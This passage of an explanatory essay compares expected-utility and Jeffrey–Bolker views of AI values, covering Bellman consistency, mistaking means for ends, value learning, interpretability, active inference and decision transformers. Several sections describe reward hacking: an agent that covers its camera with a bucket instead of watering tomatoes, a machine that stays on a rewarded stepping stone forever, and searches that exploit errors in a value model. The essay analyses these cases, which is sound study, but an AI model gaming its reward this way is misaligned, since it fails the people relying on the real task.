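But they have to know the utility function. If the AI values a cure by treatment 1 twice as much, perhaps because it has fewer side effects, the same switch implies a cure rate of only 40%. Levine reports that nobody can recover both the goal and the model from behaviour without further assumptions. Neither Savage's theorem nor Bolker's removes this difficulty, as the examples of the paralysed man's wife and the two tenants showed. The difficulty is worse with people because they make mistakes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that even a preference for simple explanations doesn't rule out that a person is trying to satisfy their preferences as *little* as possible.

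### Value functions in reinforcement learning

Many reinforcement-learning programs keep a value function, which estimates the total reward still to come from a given situation. "The delivery robot is at the junction" is an event that is true in many possible histories, and the program assigns it a value without describing any of those histories in full. Apart from rewards the robot has already received, this value is a desirability.

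Value functions must satisfy a consistency condition called the Bellman equation. The value of a situation equals the reward received there plus the average value of the situations that may come next, weighted by their probabilities. If rewards arrive only at the end, this equation is the averaging formula. For example, "The robot is at the junction" can be true in two incompatible ways, since the robot may go on to the customer or to the wrong address.

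The weights in the average include the probabilities of the robot's own later choices, as they did for the agent that might blunder after staying on. Programs that learn the value of the best possible behaviour take a maximum over their own choices instead of an average. The two methods give the same answer for an agent that is certain to choose the best option.

As with the two kinds of diamond, many sets of values satisfy the equation. Suppose the robot has a 75% chance of reaching the customer and a 25% chance of reaching the wrong address.

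| V(customer) | V(wrong address) | V(junction) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | −2 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | 10 | 1 |

Every row is consistent, including the last, in which the robot would rather deliver to the wrong address. A reward for reaching the customer and a penalty for reaching the wrong address select the first row, and the equation then gives the junction's value from those two values. Demski compares this process with the way a Jeffrey–Bolker agent can re-estimate an event from its parts, and acknowledges that one must still explain where the information originally comes from. He would allow many kinds of feedback, including abstract judgements about what is good that are hard to apply to particular cases.

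*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) discusses methods that improve a language model's answers without outside feedback, by making them fit together better. These methods have matched training on correct answers. The paper traces the supervision to the pretrained model rather than to coherence alone. That model has already learned a great deal from human writing, so coherent answers that also fit what it learned are likely to be right. Something similar might work for values if human writing has already given a model roughly the right ones, but it could not correct a model that began with the last row of the table.

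### Mistaking values for rewards

An event's desirability already accounts for what the event leads to, so a designer who adds up desirabilities over time will count the same benefit repeatedly. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) show how badly this can go in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. In their example, a machine spends most of its time in a common state, from which it has a small chance at each step of reaching a stepping stone. It can stay there or move to the goal, and after reaching the goal it returns to the common state. Suppose the chance is 1% and the reward at the goal is 100.

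| State | Reward | Value, compared with the common state |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Common state | 0 | 0 |
| Stepping stone | −1 | about 97 |
| Goal | 100 | about 99 |

The stepping stone has a high value only because the goal comes next. The best policy is to keep moving. A round trip takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. But if a designer uses the last column as the reward, the machine can collect about 97 per step by staying on the stepping stone forever, while its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible result. A much smaller mistake has the same effect. If the designer gets only the stepping stone's reward wrong and sets it at 5, staying there earns 5 per step, while round trips earn 105/102, or about 1.03.

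Systems that learn rewards from people's choices can mistake what people want as a means for what they want for its own sake. For example, Alice might pick vegetables over ice cream because she likes vegetables or because she wants to be healthy. A common method assumes that people compare short sequences of events only by the rewards within them. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people also consider where each sequence leads, and they compare single steps from the same starting point, the method recovers the value function instead of the reward function, up to a constant.

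The same confusion made a language model appear to dislike fire stations. Utility over outcomes has an advantage here because a reward function specifies which things are ends in themselves, whereas the desirability of "Alice eats vegetables" combines the taste with the expected benefit to her health. A Jeffrey–Bolker agent can recover the distinction by comparing more specific events, such as "she eats vegetables and is healthy" and "she eats ice cream and is healthy", but its designer has to know that the comparison is needed.

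### When nobody can supply the right values

A reward or a human judgement provides content, but it may be incorrect, or there may be no fact that would make it correct. *Value learning in the absence of ground truth*, a 2024 survey, assumes that people have no single, unchanging set of values for an AI to learn. Someone who thinks it is fine to leave parties early may think it wrong at a sister's bachelorette party, and no list of rules will anticipate every such exception.

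One approach in the survey comes from Louis Narens and Brian Skyrms. Alice and Bob both want the last cookie. Bob says eating it would give him 3.5 units of happiness and Alice says it would give her 1, but their units may differ, and no observer can convert one into the other. On this view, no fact settles who should have the cookie. Alice and Bob reach a convention, which could have been different, and the theory tries to predict which one. An AI could then aim at the convention instead of the truth.

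Zhi-Xuan and colleagues instead want an AI to follow standards that suit its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people it affects have negotiated. Both proposals give a reason to choose one row of the delivery robot's table over another, which the table itself did not. Neither depends on whether the chosen values attach to outcomes or to events, although somebody would still have to make the agreed values consistent.

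### Separate models for probability and value

A designer who wants to keep beliefs apart from values can train them separately. In *dream truth and good*, Demski complains that today's language models mix the abilities to continue any text plausibly, tell the truth, and be good. He suggests training these in layers, so that the layer for goodness can draw on the layer for truth.

Nesov replied with a design taken directly from Jeffrey–Bolker theory. A language model already gives a probability P to each piece of text. Nesov would train a second model to estimate P × V, which he calls "shouldness", and divide by P to get V. He chose P × V because it adds up like a probability, so the shouldness of an unfinished text is the sum of the shouldness of all its possible continuations. If we add a constant to make every value positive and rescale the total to 1, a model can build up shouldness word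 by word, as language models do with probability.

| Reply | P | P × V | V |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common but mediocre | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Rare but good | 0.01 | 0.02 | 2 |
| Bizarre, estimated correctly | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 1 |
| Bizarre, with a tiny error | 0.000001 | 0.000011 | 11 |

In the last row, an error of 0.00001 in the second model makes a bizarre reply look better than any other. A program that searches for the highest ratio will tend to find such errors. Nesov anticipates this and suggests keeping the system close to the original language model. The second model also needs examples of what is good, so the problem of feedback shifts to supplying those examples.

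Expected-utility theory permits the same design, since one can define P × V in it too. But someone who thinks in terms of utilities of outcomes would be less likely to consider training a model on that quantity, so the choice of framework can affect what engineers try.

### Tampering with the reward

Thorstad mentions an agent that researchers rewarded for reducing the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see. It learned to put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Suppose there are ten plants, and that an agent that kept watering would leave two of them dry.

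| | Dry plants | Dry plants the agent sees | Value if it cares about the plants | Value if it cares about what it sees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Water the plants | 2 | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| Wear the bucket | 10 | 0 | −10 | 0 |

Both theories can describe an agent that cares about the plants and one that cares only about its observations, because utility and desirability can each depend on either. Demski notes that letting preferences concern more than observations conflicts with standard reinforcement learning "in a way that matters", but he lists this as a feature of the view he is criticizing, in which utility is a function of worlds. This conflict therefore cannot be an argument for putting values on events.

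Thinking about events does make one design mistake easier to see. For an agent that cares about the plants, "I see no dry plants" is normally excellent news because it is evidence that the plants are wet, but "I see no dry plants and I have a bucket over my head" is terrible news. An agent that chooses by the desirability of its actions evaluates the second event, so it doesn't put the bucket on. If a designer finds that the first event is desirable and makes it the agent's goal, the agent will put the bucket on.

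The harder problem is making an agent care about the plants. If nobody wears a bucket during training, the two value columns agree, so the feedback can't distinguish them. Levine adds that an agent trained on a reward often doesn't adopt that reward as its goal, so researchers have to examine the trained system to learn what it cares about.

### What to look for inside a model

Interpretability researchers study how neural networks represent things internally. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) argues that because language models represent directions and colours, we should take seriously the possibility that they also represent whether a sentence is true. Measuring such beliefs could help researchers predict, and perhaps change, what a model will do.

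The framework affects where we first look for a model's values. Somebody who expects a utility function will search for a component that takes in a complete imagined future and produces a score. Somebody who expects desirabilities will search for many local estimates attached to concepts such as "the customer has the parcel", and check whether the estimates obey the averaging formula. If the first search finds nothing, the model may still have goals.

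Finding local estimates wouldn't refute expected-utility theory either, because a program that maximizes expected utility may store conditional expectations to save time. To find out how a program works, researchers could locate its internal values for the junction and its two branches, then raise the value of reaching the customer by 4. If the program recalculates the junction's value from the branches each time it needs that value, the result should rise at once by 0.75 × 4 = 3. If it stores the junction's value separately, the stored value should stay the same until the program learns more. The two kinds of program may make identical choices in ordinary use but respond differently when someone tries to correct one of their values.

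Examining an AI model's internals might also settle which pair of P and V describes it when many pairs fit the ranking its choices reveal. The theorem by Richens and Everitt recovers a causal model from an agent's behaviour, but it does not show how, or whether, the agent represents that model internally. Suppose researchers found the probabilities an AI model uses to predict what it will observe. If it used the same probabilities in its evaluations, they would pick out one pair of P and V. If it used different probabilities for the two purposes, neither theory would describe it well.

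### Goals and predictions in place of utilities

Some recent proposals don't use utilities. Levine compares the usual picture of an agent with active inference, a picture from neuroscience in which the agent's goal is a probability distribution g over the observations it would like to receive. An agent whose distribution is concentrated on a body temperature of 37°C finds cold surprising, so it puts on a coat.

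Much of this is redescription. If we set the utility of an observation equal to the logarithm of its probability under g, then minimizing expected surprise is the same as maximizing expected utility. For example, if g assigns probability 0.8 to "warm" and 0.2 to "cold", their utilities are about −0.22 and −1.61. Levine notes that this utility depends only on observations, so a tomato-watering agent built this way would have reason to wear a bucket that makes every tomato look watered.

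Active inference also has a second term, which rewards the agent for expecting to learn something, and this term does not fit averaging. Suppose an agent likes a red room and a blue room equally. If it plans to enter the red room, it will learn nothing new from the colour of the walls. If it follows a random policy that picks each room with probability 1/2, it will learn from the walls which room it is in, and Levine's formula gives the policy a bonus of ln 2, or about 0.69. The agent therefore prefers the random policy to either room, although averaging requires all three to be equally good. A sceptic can restore averaging by splitting the outcomes according to what the agent knew beforehand, so that arriving in the red room by surprise differs from arriving there as planned. Active inference is therefore a real alternative to both theories if only the rooms matter, but a redescription if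 the agent's beliefs count as part of the outcome.

A commenter on the essay *On Goal-Models* describes another kind of agent, the decision transformer, which learns to predict records of behaviour, such as games of Atari. To choose a move, the program predicts what the player would do next given that the player eventually wins, and samples from that prediction. It has no utility function or reward function.

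The program also doesn't reliably choose the best move. Suppose players make move A 90% of the time and win half of those games, and make move B 10% of the time and win 90% of those. Move A then appears in 0.45/(0.45 + 0.09), or about 83%, of the games they win, so the program usually plays A, although B is much more likely to win. If winning is worth 1 and losing 0, the desirabilities are 0.5 for A and 0.9 for B. The program selects moves in proportion to P × V, probability times desirability, instead of choosing the highest V. This is a different decision rule applied to the same probabilities and values, not a rival to either theory of value. But it does show that a fairly competent agent doesn't need a component that scores worlds.

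*On Goal-Models* proposes that an agent has two models of the same type, one of how the world is and one of how it wants the world to be. The essay describes utility functions as global but shallow, because they score every possible world by a few simple features, and goal-models as local but deep. An architect may have a detailed vision of a cathedral and work towards it, yet be unable to score the alternatives or say what chance of one cathedral is worth a given chance of another. A rocket also corrects its course towards a target without calculating how bad each possible miss would be.

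Both theories require a ranking, so such an agent is a further alternative to the extent that it doesn't rank options that fall short of its goal. Another commenter on the essay suggests that one can sometimes extract a preference ordering from a goal-model, though perhaps only a partial one or one limited to a particular area. If the architect makes consistent choices between safe designs and risky ones that are closer to the vision, an observer can begin to fit probabilities and values to those choices. Until then, the goal-model may still guide the architect's work, but both theories can describe only the few comparisons the architect is prepared to make.
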